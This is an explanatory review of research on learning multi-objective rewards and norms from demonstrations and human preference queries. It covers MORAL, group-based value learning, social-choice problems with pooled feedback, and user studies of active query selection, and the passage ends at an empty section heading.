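The counting argument gave a minimum of about nine noiseless answers for three components, so 10 to 25 is a good result. The much larger bounds for noisy answers do not apply, because this program always gives the same answer to the same question.

With very few questions, active selection did worse than random selection. Peschl suspects this is because the robot trains on the average of the posterior. If the program's target is an equal mix, the prior already has the right average, and the first informative answer moves it away. The average returns only after later answers have ruled out weights on the other sides. A random question does less damage because it moves the average less. The choice of targets probably adds to this effect, because many are close to an equal mix, and a robot that has learned nothing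 already does well on those.

Asking more random questions did not reliably help. In the published experiment, 50 gave a worse result than 25. Peschl and colleagues think this is because each question compares two of the robot's own practice runs. Once the robot has settled on a way of working, two randomly chosen runs look much alike, so the answer mostly repeats earlier ones. Active selection searches for pairs that still differ.

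### Random answers

Peschl and colleagues simulated unreliable people by replacing some of the answers with coin flips. About half of the coin flips are right by chance, so replacing 30% of the answers makes about 15% of all answers wrong.

In Emergency, with 25 questions, the average result hardly changed even at a rate of 30%, although individual runs varied more. Delivery was more sensitive. With 50 questions, the deviation rose sharply at a rate of 10%, when only about one answer in 20 was wrong, and more slowly after that. Even at 30%, active questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers, so asking informative questions mattered more than getting every answer right.

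Coin flips are a crude imitation of human error. They are equally likely on easy and difficult questions, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model mistakes occur mainly on close calls. In this respect the test may be harder than questioning a real person. But coin flips favour neither answer, so the errors they cause tend to cancel out over many questions. If a person always judged a run by how it ended, the mistakes would all be biased in the same direction, and asking more questions would make the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

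### Learning from answers alone

Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and others. It trains a single neural network to predict which of two runs the respondent will prefer, and uses the network's output as the reward. It uses no demonstrations and no hand-written reward. These are the results in Emergency, averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations:

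| Method | People saved, out of 6 | Steps at the extinguisher, out of 75 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 ± 0.13 | 40.1 ± 2.9 | 25 |
| One reward learned from answers | 5.62 ± 0.17 | 12.3 ± 3.0 | 1,000 |

The two methods did about equally well on the norm but differed greatly on the task, for which MORAL had the reward from the start. The other method had to infer the extinguisher's value from the answers, which depended on the extinguisher only when two runs saved the same number of people. Peschl and colleagues also suspect that the network forgot about the extinguisher as it learned to save more people. The training curves fit this explanation, since the method learned to use the extinguisher first and to save people later.

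The comparison is also uneven because MORAL chose its questions actively and the rival method did not. The original version of the rival method trains several networks and asks about pairs on which they disagree, but Peschl left this out because its inventors had noted that it sometimes hurts performance. However, the rival trained for 12 million steps, while MORAL trained for six to nine million in total, depending on which of the paper's two figures for its second stage is correct.

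In Delivery, the rival received 5,000 answers from a program that preferred whichever run was closer to MORAL's own average results for parcels, people, tiles and vases. It could not be given the same answers as MORAL because MORAL's respondent ignored vases, and the rival had no demonstrations from which to learn about them. With this program, the rival could at best match MORAL, because the program would mark a run down if the robot helped more people than MORAL's robot did.

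Peschl and colleagues ran this comparison for three targets, each favouring one objective. The rival method roughly reproduced the desired proportions but completed less work. It also failed to learn to avoid vases for the two targets that favoured a norm. The researchers suspect that runs with few broken vases were too rare among the pairs for the network to learn the pattern. If so, demonstrations have an advantage, because they can show that people avoid something without anyone having to ask about it.

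Counting only answers exaggerates how much work MORAL saves, because in Delivery it needed 2,000 demonstrations as well as 25 answers. Answering 5,000 questions means watching 10,000 runs, while MORAL required people, or here programs, to perform 2,000 runs and watch 50. Counted in runs, the saving is about five to one rather than 200 to one, and performing a run is usually more work than watching it. The saving would be larger if the demonstrations already existed, for example as recordings of everyday behaviour.

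A fairer baseline would have started from the same demonstrations. Peschl mentions a version of the baseline that pretrains on demonstrations, but tests only the version without pretraining. The thesis describes MORAL as more flexible and as needing more kinds of supervision, not as superior.

### A respondent who wants broken vases

Peschl and colleagues also tested a hostile respondent. They removed the task reward, kept the two learned rewards, and had a program answer all 25 questions in favour of the run with more broken vases. Averaged over the three training runs, the number of broken vases still fell during training.

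Both components penalised broken vases, and the prior rules out negative weights, so no answer could turn the penalty into a reward.

Peschl supports this with a theorem that uses the weighted geometric mean described earlier. Let A be a set of unwanted runs, |A| the number of runs in it, and δᵢ an upper limit on the probability that demonstrator i's learned reward gives to any one of them. Then the combined policy produces a run from A with a probability of at most

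|A| × δ₁^w₁ × … × δₖ^wₖ / Z

where Z is the sum of p₁(τ)^w₁ × … × pₖ(τ)^wₖ over all possible runs. If the demonstrators almost never break vases, the δs are small and so is the top of the fraction.

The proof lets the δs shrink while Z stays the same. But Z measures how much the demonstrators' behaviour overlaps, and it can be tiny too. In the earlier table with four possible runs, Z was about 0.37, which is why the combined policy broke vases nearly three times as often as either demonstrator. Now consider an invented pair of extreme specialists with equal weights:

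| Run | Helper | Cleaner | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only helps | 99.9% | 0.000001% | 8% |
| Only cleans | 0.000001% | 99.9% | 8% |
| Breaks a vase | 0.1% | 0.1% | 83% |

Each specialist breaks a vase only once in 1,000 runs, but this is the behaviour they have most in common, so the combined policy breaks one most of the time.

The protection therefore requires that every component come from a demonstrator who avoids the harm, and that the harm be rare even compared with the acceptable behaviour the demonstrators share. The second condition seems to hold in Delivery, where both demonstrators move around the same crowded grid and steer around the same vases. The first fails as soon as the designer adds the task reward, which is why robots with more weight on parcels broke more vases. MORAL is usually used for agents that have a task, and those agents do not have this guarantee.

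### How simulated experts differ from people

The simulated demonstrators were unusually easy to learn from. Each actually maximised a reward, represented one main norm, and supplied as many labelled runs as the experiment needed. Peschl cites research on simulated walking robots in which artificial demonstrations affected how well adversarial inverse reinforcement learning performed, and expects artificial answers to inflate MORAL's results as well.

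The simulated respondents were equally convenient because they counted every parcel correctly, answered without fatigue over millions of training steps, and kept the same target throughout. A person might notice different things in a run, or change their mind about what they want after watching the robot. The simulations also cannot show whether anyone would want a fixed ratio of parcels to people helped.

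Useful comparisons were easy to find in these gridworlds. Delivery, for example, has 44 objects in 256 cells, so even an untrained robot often encounters objects that matter. Peschl expects active selection to have less of an advantage where such encounters are rarer, and suggests training a separate exploration policy to produce informative runs.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) later tested MORAL outside grid worlds, though still with simulated experts. In *LEMUR*, they rebuilt it as a baseline for their own method and ran it on simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a one-legged robot hop. They allowed it up to 5,000 questions and replaced its training algorithm with one that needs less practice, which improved its results.

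MORAL made early progress on the lander and the hopper but did not sustain it. On the hopper, its returns peaked partway through training and then declined. On a third task, a running robot, its estimated weights collapsed. Adikari and colleagues attribute the decline to the learned rewards, which stay fixed while the policy moves into situations the demonstrations did not cover.

Their comparison favours their method because it trains six policies and scores the best one for each simulated teacher, while MORAL produces only one policy. But this can't explain why MORAL's returns fell during training. A shortage of answers is also an unlikely cause, since the budget was 200 times the 25 questions that had been enough in the grid worlds.

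## Experiments with simulated societies of many value systems

MORAL learns norms from several demonstrators, but one person answers the queries, so that person alone sets the weights that determine how the robot treats everybody. If that person cares only about delivering parcels, the robot may learn the norm of helping people perfectly from a demonstrator and still hardly ever help. Letting several people take turns answering doesn't solve this, because MORAL would treat their disagreements as mistakes and settle on a mixture that none of them chose.

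In February 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proposed a method that allows for such differences. It learns one reward vector for the whole society, with one component for the meaning of each value, and sorts people into groups, each with its own weights and policy. Unlike MORAL, it learns the reward components from comparisons too, so it needs no demonstrations.

### Two kinds of comparison

Each person compares a pair of trajectories. For every value, they say which trajectory is more in line with it. They also say which one they prefer overall, given how much each value matters to them. Ties are allowed.

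One of the two test environments, Firefighters, shows why both kinds of question are useful. The agent has to rescue people from a burning building and put out the fire. The two values are professionalism, which means following best practice, and proximity, which means saving lives above all else. In a severe fire, studying the building first earns 1 point for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity, while evacuating somebody at once earns 0.2 and 1. Judging by this step alone, a person prefers to study the building if they put more than about 65% of the weight on professionalism, and to evacuate somebody if they put less. The agent learns the rewards from the questions about single values and the weights from the overall question.

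Three measures describe how well a solution fits a society. All of them use the discordance d between two rankings, which is the share of trajectory pairs that the rankings order differently. For n people,

coherence of a value = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ d(learned ranking for the value, person j's ranking for the value)

representativeness = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ d(overall ranking of person j's group, person j's overall ranking)

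conciseness = the smallest d(ranking of group l, ranking of group l′) over all pairs of different groups

Coherence is high if people share the learned meaning of a value. A representativeness of 0.9 means that the groups' weights reproduce 90% of their members' overall preferences, on average. Conciseness is high if even the two most similar groups often disagree. Giving every person a separate group would make representativeness high, but conciseness would fall towards zero. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore look for the groups and weights that minimise

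(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

using the reward vector with the highest coherence.

### How the algorithm finds the groups

The algorithm first fits a rough solution to a fixed set of recorded comparisons, 100 of each kind per person. It then repeats five steps:

1. Act in the environment with the weights of a randomly chosen group, and store what happens.
2. At regular intervals, pick pairs of trajectories from this practice and ask a random sample of people both kinds of question about each pair.
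3. Move each person to the group whose weights best reproduce that person's overall answers.
4. Adjust the reward vector and the groups' weights to fit the answers under the Bradley-Terry model.
5. Update the stored rewards and train the policy on them.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to sort data into groups while also estimating what each group is like. This procedure can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so the first stage also tries random changes, such as adding or removing a group. The designer sets only a maximum number of groups. The algorithm merges two groups if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

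In step 4, the algorithm could fit the overall answers by distorting what "professionalism" means, because those answers depend on the rewards as well as the weights. To prevent this, it penalizes errors on the single-value questions, and raises the penalty for whichever value is furthest below its best coherence so far.

The policy is one neural network that takes the weights as an input, π(a | s, w). It learns by Envelope Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward vector of each action for many different weights. The designer enters a group's weights to get that group's policy, and can enter new weights without retraining if the group changes its mind.

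### A rival that asks one teacher about every tradeoff

Much of this design comes from *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025). Its method, Pb-MORL, also learns a reward vector and a weight-conditioned policy from comparisons, but it relies on one teacher who can make these comparisons under any weights. A typical question would be which of two drives is better if speed counts for 70% and safety for 30%.

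Mu and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher's answers are enough to find every policy in the convex coverage set. They also show that questions with all the weight on one objective can recover the rest of the Pareto front, because the answers show whether one policy beats another on every objective. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask the same single-value questions.

In the experiments, a program acted as the teacher and calculated its answers from the true rewards. Pb-MORL performed about as well as an algorithm trained on those rewards in two of three standard test worlds and came close in the third. It outperformed that algorithm in simulated energy storage and highway driving. The teacher's answers can't have contained more information than the true rewards, so the learned rewards were probably easier to optimise.

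A program can answer preference queries under any weights, but a person would have to imagine caring about safety more or less than they actually do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this by asking people only for their own views.

### Results in two simulated societies

In the second environment, a car has to reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumpy roads (comfort). To create each society, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained a reference algorithm on the true rewards and chose weights that led to different policies on its front. The society in the firefighters environment had 15 simulated people, three for each of five value systems, and the one in the car environment had 28, two for each of 14 value systems.

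They ran each method ten times with different random seeds. Pb-MORL doesn't form groups, so they gave it evenly spaced weights, assigned each person to the best-fitting ones and dropped any that nobody needed. They also trained Pb-MORL for longer to make up for the recorded comparisons that their own method started with.

The last two rows of the table describe the groups' policies. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible returns the policies cover, given here as a percentage of the reference algorithm's hypervolume. Maximum utility loss is the most that the policies' weighted return falls short of the reference front's under any weights.

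| Measure | Firefighters, group method | Firefighters, Pb-MORL | Car, group method | Car, Pb-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.922 | 0.908 | 0.890 |
| Coherence, averaged over values | 0.959 | 0.892 | 0.839 | 0.761 |
| Conciseness | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| Hypervolume | 96% | 77% | 95% | 97% |
| Maximum utility loss | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.52 | 1.78 |

In Firefighters, the group method was clearly better than Pb-MORL. It usually found four groups, close to the true five, while Pb-MORL usually found two. In the car domain, it was better at learning what the values mean, especially safety, with a coherence of 0.88 against 0.75. But its policies were about as good as Pb-MORL's, and the difference in utility loss was small compared with the variation between runs. Comfort was hard for both methods to learn, and even the group method got about one in four comfort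 comparisons wrong.

A third method learned only from the recorded comparisons, without queries about the agent's own behaviour during training. In Firefighters it reproduced 91.5% of people's overall preferences on new pairs, almost as many as Pb-MORL, but its policies were useless, with a hypervolume of zero. A reward can thus predict people's answers about recorded behaviour and still fail when an agent maximises it. This is good evidence for using queries during training, as MORAL also does.

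The group method has weaknesses too. In Firefighters, only 47.1% of the groups' weights on average, or about two of the four, led to a policy exactly on the true front, compared with 40.8% for Pb-MORL. The misses were mostly small, since a utility loss of 0.17 is minor when good policies earn around six points. Sometimes two groups with different preferences ended up with the same policy, which is not necessarily an error because a range of weights can select one policy.

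The societies also suited the method, because all the simulated people shared one reward vector, and so agreed completely on what each value means, and they came in identical pairs or trios. The experiments show that the algorithm can find groups that exist, but not whether real people form such groups. Some evidence on that comes from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which applied an earlier version of the algorithm, for one-off decisions, to travel choices. The groups it found also reflected the purpose of people's trips, such as shopping or business. The same paper warns that people in multicultural societies may not agree on what a value means.

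### Millions of answers

The supplementary settings show how many comparisons the method requests during training:

| Setting | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of questions | 200,000 steps / 500 = 400 | 200,000 steps / 800 = 250 |
| Pairs per round | 300 | 200 |
| People asked per round | 11 | 15 |
| Questions per pair | 3 | 4 |
| Total answers | 3.96 million | 3 million |
| Answers per person | 264,000 | about 107,000 |

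At ten seconds per answer, each person in Firefighters would need 733 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their feedback as less demanding than Pb-MORL's, which is true of each question, but by the same calculation Pb-MORL received only about 1.5 million answers in Firefighters and 0.94 million in the car domain. They acknowledge that real applications need fewer queries.

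Most of these answers are used to learn the rewards. A combined design could learn the components from demonstrations, as MORAL does, and then ask each person only about the weights. If 25 answers per person were enough, as in the delivery world, 15 people would give 375 answers in total. The designer could then sort people into groups by comparing their estimated weights.

### Who should choose when people disagree

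One policy per group works well if people use the agent separately, as with a private car, but it doesn't determine what a shared robot should do in a corridor that everybody uses. Because representativeness is an average, a high score can also hide a person who is badly served by their group's policy. In a society of 15, a score of 0.968 could mean that the groups' weights match all the preferences of 14 people but only 52% of the last person's, which is barely better than chance.

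LEMUR, a method by Adikari and colleagues, learns one reward from each teacher's comparisons and trains a set of policies that weight the teachers differently. Each stakeholder then picks a policy from the set, so the method never has to learn the weights from answers to queries. Adikari and colleagues also keep the teachers separate because ordinary operators can see whether a robot has grasped an object, but it takes an expert to judge long-term wear. LEMUR too assumes that different people can have different policies.

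If there can be only one policy, either one person decides or some rule combines the preferences. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem, a result about such rules, to learning from human feedback. The theorem covers rules that rank at least three options and work for any set of individual rankings. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, always produces a consistent ranking, and ranks any two options without regard to the others, then one person decides everything. Letting a single respondent decide, as MORAL does, meets all these conditions, which suggests that the conditions alone are a poor test of fairness.

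Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A rule that also uses the strength of people's preferences can avoid the theorem's impossibility result, and estimated weights provide this information. The simplest such rule estimates each person's weights separately, scales them to sum to 1, and averages them. This rule always respects unanimity, because if Δ is the difference in returns between two runs and wⱼ · Δ is positive for every person j, then the average of the wⱼ also gives a positive score.

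The scaling matters because the size of the weights in MORAL reflects how consistently a person answers, so without scaling, the most consistent people would count for more. Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose three of five people put 55% of their weight on parcels and 45% on helping, and the other two put everything on helping. The average weight on parcels is 33%, so the robot gives up a parcel to help one more person, although three people would prefer the parcel.

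### When pooled answers overrule everybody

When training language models, developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward with the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward is flexible enough, it ranks options by their Borda score, which counts how often people prefer an option to each of the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though most people like blue best.

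Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that pooling can go further and contradict a preference that everybody shares. Their result concerns rewards that are weighted sums of known features, like MORAL's. An invented example shows how this happens. Two respondents care only about parcels and a third cares only about people helped. They compare every pair of these four runs, which last a month each:

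| Run | Parcels | People helped | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | −1.36 |
| B | 11 | 61 | −1.38 |
| C | 20 | 40 | −0.96 |
| D | 70 | 10 | −0.50 |

All three respondents prefer B to A because B does better on both parcels and people helped. But the best Bradley-Terry fit to their pooled answers gives each parcel a weight of −0.004 and each person helped a weight of −0.022, so B scores lower than A.

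The other five pairs cause the problem. The respondents split two to one on each of them, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.69 for the majority's choice. Two coefficients can't produce exactly that lead on all five pairs, and the fit comes closest when both are negative. A and B are so similar that the unanimous answer has little influence on the fit.

Ge and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the same failure can occur with any method that minimises a convex measure of disagreement, even if everybody ranks all the options. Such methods can also fail to reproduce a majority ranking that the reward could have represented. The printed proof gives one group of voters weights that don't produce the ranking it needs. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that this slip can be corrected, and giving those voters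 a larger weight on the second feature is enough.

MORAL's ban on negative weights would prevent the mistake in the example, since B beats A under any positive weights. But the ban doesn't ensure in general that the robot follows preferences all respondents share. Suppose one respondent puts 40% of the weight on parcels and another puts 60%, but the pooled fit puts 90% on them. The robot would then give up helping two people for one extra parcel, a trade both respondents reject. Averaging separately estimated weights can't cause this, because the average always lies between 40% and 60%.

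Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a more flexible reward isn't enough to solve the problem. They simplify the counterexample from six options to four, and prove that the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Unanimity matters more in that setting because a few principles agree more often than a large crowd does.

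Hollender and Kraiczy also find a condition that restores unanimity for weighted sums. The differences between the compared options must point in all directions equally often and have equal lengths, and at least two voters must have different priorities. Majority rankings can still fail under this condition. The condition conflicts with active query selection, which concentrates on the most informative comparisons, but only if the designer pools several people's answers. When each person's weights have their own posterior, people can even answer different questions.

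Other replies change the fitting rule. Ge and colleagues fill a ranking from the top, choosing for each position the option that beats the most others by majority vote, as long as some weighted sum can produce the ranking and the choice violates no unanimous preference. This rule reproduces any majority ranking that a weighted sum can represent, but it requires the majority's choice for every pair, which takes many more answers than estimating a few weights.

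Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each option's score depart slightly from the weighted sum, and look for the smallest departures that satisfy both requirements. These departures don't carry over to new options, so the researchers also adjust the weighted sum to violate fewer preferences without them. On real data from a deliberation experiment, the adjusted sum had 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than a Bradley-Terry fit.

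In a large society, it may be impossible for a reward to match the majority's rankings. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that as the number of people grows, majority preferences become almost certain to form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No reward can reproduce such a cycle. Unanimous preferences never form one, so a designer can always require a reward to respect them.

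## Studies in which people answered the queries

In both tests of MORAL described so far, by Peschl and colleagues in 2022 and by Adikari and colleagues in 2026, programs demonstrated the norms and answered the questions. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a system with people in both roles. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people answered questions about a robot, a picture or a cancer treatment. In one of these studies, the same people also gave demonstrations.

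### Questions that people can answer

Volume removal, the criterion that MORAL uses to choose questions, gives its highest score to two identical runs. The score is the smaller of the volumes that the two answers would remove. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these volumes add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 0.5. Identical runs reach that maximum because every candidate weight vector gives each answer a probability of 50%.

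Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved the general version in *Asking Easy Questions*: a question with K identical options reaches the maximum of 1 − 1/K. They think volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck before it finds this one. Near-ties are a more common problem. If a person's preferred speed for a robot could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal favours asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

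Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the highest information gain instead:

I(w; q) = H(q) − E_w[ H(q | w) ]

Here q is the answer, w is the weights, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. H(q) is the agent's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the weights, which reflects how unsure the person is. A good question is therefore one whose answer the agent can't predict but the person can give with confidence. The difference between the two terms equals the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior, which is how much the agent expects to learn about the weights from the answer.

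The three equally likely candidates from the earlier example, with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the first component, show how far the two criteria can diverge. The last column uses volume removal with a different likelihood, explained below.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal, substitute likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical runs | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Runs A and B | 0.48 | 0.03 bits | 0.11 |
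| Two runs that differ ten times as much as A and B | 0.42 | 0.64 bits | 0.33 |

Volume removal ranks these questions in exactly the wrong order.

MORAL has the flaw as published, but its experiments may not have had it. Peschl and colleagues write their selection rule with the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability and introduce a substitute likelihood, min(1, exp(w · Δ)), only for sampling the posterior. If their code also used the substitute to select questions, the experiments did not have the flaw. For identical runs the difference in returns, Δ, is zero, so the substitute gives both answers a probability of 1. Neither answer then removes any volume, and the pair scores 0. In the table, volume removal with this substitute ranks the questions in the same order as information gain.

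The gridworld results can't show how much this matters with people, because the programs that answered the questions were as reliable on close choices as on easy ones, whereas a person faced with many close choices would have to guess.

### What people thought of the questions

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the criteria with simulated users, 100 for each of four tasks. In all four, choosing questions by information gain led to the right weights faster. It also led to fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions, when a mistake can misdirect later ones. Adding an "about equal" option reduced mistakes and sped up learning under both criteria, but information gain still performed better.

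Real people's true weights are unknown, so researchers cannot count their wrong answers in the same way. Bıyık and colleagues instead asked participants how easy the questions were and which final behaviour they preferred. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated machine that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. For each task, a participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each question.

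| Task | What the robot had to weigh | Easier questions | Pairs that looked the same | Preferred behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | Lane position, speed, heading, distance to another car | Information gain | Fewer with information gain | Information gain |
| Simulated tosser | Distance, height, flips, closeness to a basket | Information gain | Fewer with information gain | Information gain |
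| Robot arm | Closeness to the goal, height above the table, distance from an obstacle | Information gain | No significant difference | Not tested |

For the last column, each participant saw one behaviour optimised for each set of learned weights and said which suited them better. Bıyık and colleagues skipped this step for the arm because optimising its movements would have taken too long.

The random order and the blinding make the result on ease fairly convincing despite the small samples. But the study compares two active criteria and doesn't test whether active selection saves human effort, because everyone answered 15 questions of each kind and nobody received randomly chosen ones. With the simulated users, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. The participants had also ranked the features in plain language beforehand, to encourage consistent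 answers, so people without that preparation might be less consistent.

The agent can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. If each question carries a penalty in bits, for example for the person's time, the agent can stop once no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, it would ask the third question in the table but not the second. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, but their proof treats later questions as if they were fixed in advance. An answer can sometimes make another question more informative, so an agent that adapts its questions may stop too early. The rule also calls for caution in MORAL, where the questions come from practice runs, because further training could produce a good pair even if the current pairs are poor.

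Someone also has to decide how many bits of information a minute of a person's time is worth. In the simulations, Bıyık and colleagues chose this value by checking when learning levelled off for one group of simulated users, then applied it to another. This method requires knowing the first group's true weights.

### Starting from a demonstration

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) combines questions with demonstrations. (It also reports the studies just described, so the two papers aren't separate evidence for information gain.) In its DemPref method, a person first demonstrates the task. Weights that give the demonstrated run a high score become more probable, by an amount that depends on how much the designer trusts the demonstration. The questions then start from this updated belief about the weights instead of a uniform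 prior.

In simulations, one demonstration saved many questions. The table shows how many it took to reach the same accuracy.

| Simulated task | With one demonstration | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 questions | 30 questions |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 questions | 35 questions |
| Robot arm | 10 questions | 20 questions |

These demonstrations came from a planner that knew the true weights, so they were much better than most people could give. More demonstrations did not always help. For the robot arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, three gave worse results than one, though better than none. Several flawed demonstrations can make the agent confident in the wrong weights, which it must then use the questions to correct.

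The study with people compared two ways of training a physical robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Fifteen people used both methods, giving five demonstrations in one, and giving one demonstration and answering 15 questions in the other. The robot chose the questions by volume removal. The researchers picked these amounts because a simulated learner did about equally well with either. They then tested the robot in layouts different from the training layout.

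People judged that the robot trained with questions did the task better, and more of them said they would choose that system again. Both differences were statistically significant. Many had found it hard to steer the arm from a keyboard, which is probably why the robot learned poorly from five demonstrations. In several cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the block was closer than in training, the robot did not try to reach the goal.

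This is the best human evidence for using demonstrations and questions to learn different things, as MORAL does. The demonstrations showed roughly what people wanted but gave a poor estimate of how they weighed reaching the goal against avoiding the block. However, no group answered questions without giving a demonstration first, so the evidence for the saving of 10 to 25 questions comes only from the simulations.

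It also doesn't carry over directly to MORAL. In DemPref, the designer writes the features, and both the demonstration and the answers help weigh them. In MORAL, the reward components are learned from the demonstrations, which usually come from people other than the respondent. A designer could borrow the idea by asking the respondent for one demonstration of the mix of work they want, then using that demonstration to narrow the prior before the first question. That would work best if the respondent can do the job well.

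Even a skilled demonstration may not show what a person wants from a robot. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Similarly, someone who squeezes past strangers in a corridor might object to the delivery robot doing the same, and could say so when comparing the robot's own runs.

The participants did not find the system with questions easier to use. The robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several people complained about the wait. One participant also had trouble working out what a question was about. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, address such complaints by choosing several questions at once. The most informative questions are often similar, so their method looks for a batch whose questions are both informative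 and different from one another. But later questions in a batch can't be chosen using the answers to earlier ones, so larger batches tend to require more questions in total.

In MORAL, most of the waiting comes from training rather than from choosing the question. A batch of five questions would still help, because the respondent could answer them in one sitting instead of returning five times. But the pairs in all five questions would come from the same stage of training, when the robot may not yet have tried the behaviour the respondent cares about most.

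### Setting limits instead of comparing pairs

Some preferences are easier to express as limits than as comparisons. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) give the example of radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A doctor may want the radiation to cover more than 95% of a tumour but accept 90% if necessary, while the dose to the bladder must stay below a fixed maximum. The desired value is a soft bound, and a limit that must not be crossed is a hard bound.

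Their system, Active-MoSH, repeats four steps:

1. Show the person a small set of options, chosen to do well under many of the weights and bounds that are still plausible.
2. Let the person move one soft or hard bound.
3. Treat the move as a ranking of the options, with those nearest the new bound ranked highest.
4. Update the probabilities of the weights and bounds, and choose new options.

A second component checks whether a better option lies just outside the stated limits. It relaxes one hard bound slightly, searches for options that would improve on the current best in some other respect, and shows them to the person.

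Chen and colleagues tested the system with 21 crowd workers, whose task was to choose an AI-generated photo for a magazine cover. Each worker received an editorial goal, such as high realism or a balance between realism and vivid colour, and used four kinds of feedback on different versions of the task. After two rounds, the workers had found better images with bounds than with pairwise comparisons or full rankings. Bounds also did better than partial rankings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

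| Average rating, out of 5 | Bounds | Pairwise comparisons | Partial ranking | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | 3.75 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Ability to express preferences | 4.25 | 3.20 | 3.58 | 2.58 |

The workers also trusted the system with bounds more than the other systems. Using it took more mental effort, perhaps because moving a slider to an exact value is harder than picking one of two pictures.

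The score for the chosen images uses a utility function built from soft and hard bounds, the form of preference that Active-MoSH assumes. A score based on a plain weighted sum might have shown a smaller advantage for Active-MoSH.

Chen and colleagues measure confidence by dividing the round in which the first good option appeared by the total number of rounds. A high value is meant to show that the person recognised a good option and stopped, but the measure can favour a slower system. Somebody who sees a good option in the first round and stops after the second scores 0.5, while somebody who needs four rounds to find one and then stops scores 1. Bounds had no significant advantage on this measure in the main comparison. They did better only after the workers had practised with them over four trials, and those workers did not get the same practice with the other kinds of feedback.

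In a separate test, a medical expert used the system to plan treatments for three past cancer patients, with six objectives and a limit of 30 minutes. The score averages each objective relative to the clinically approved plan, so a plan that matches the approved one scores 1. The expert averaged 1.11 with bounds and 0.80 with pairwise comparisons. For one patient, the plan made with bounds beat the approved plan on both tumour coverage and bladder dose. The difference between the methods is large, but it comes from one expert and three cases. What the expert learned about a case while using one method could also have helped with the next method.

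A hard bound would suit a person who wants the delivery robot to help at least two people and after that cares only about parcels. It represents this preference directly, which no fixed weights can do. However, the person has to understand the quantity being bounded. The number of people helped is easy to understand, but MORAL's learned reward for helping is the output of a neural network, so nobody could sensibly set a minimum of, say, 0.7 for it. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because the person only has to look at what the robot does. To use bounds, the designer would have to count people helped separately, which would bring back some of the hand-written specification that learning from demonstrations was supposed to avoid.

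### Choices and reasons in a policy survey

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) come closer to questions of value than the studies of robot arms and magazine covers. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, they estimated how each person ranks values, using a large survey about the energy transition in which people chose between policy options and explained their choices in writing. Sometimes the choice suggested one ranking and the written reason another, and the estimates improved when the method dealt with such conflicts explicitly.

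They also tried an active strategy that used these conflicts to decide where to seek more information, but it did not substantially outperform similar baselines. One plausible reason is that a program first has to infer which values a written reason expresses. Some apparent conflicts will be errors from this step, and the strategy will direct some of its queries to them because it overestimates what the answers would teach.

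### How far this evidence extends to norms

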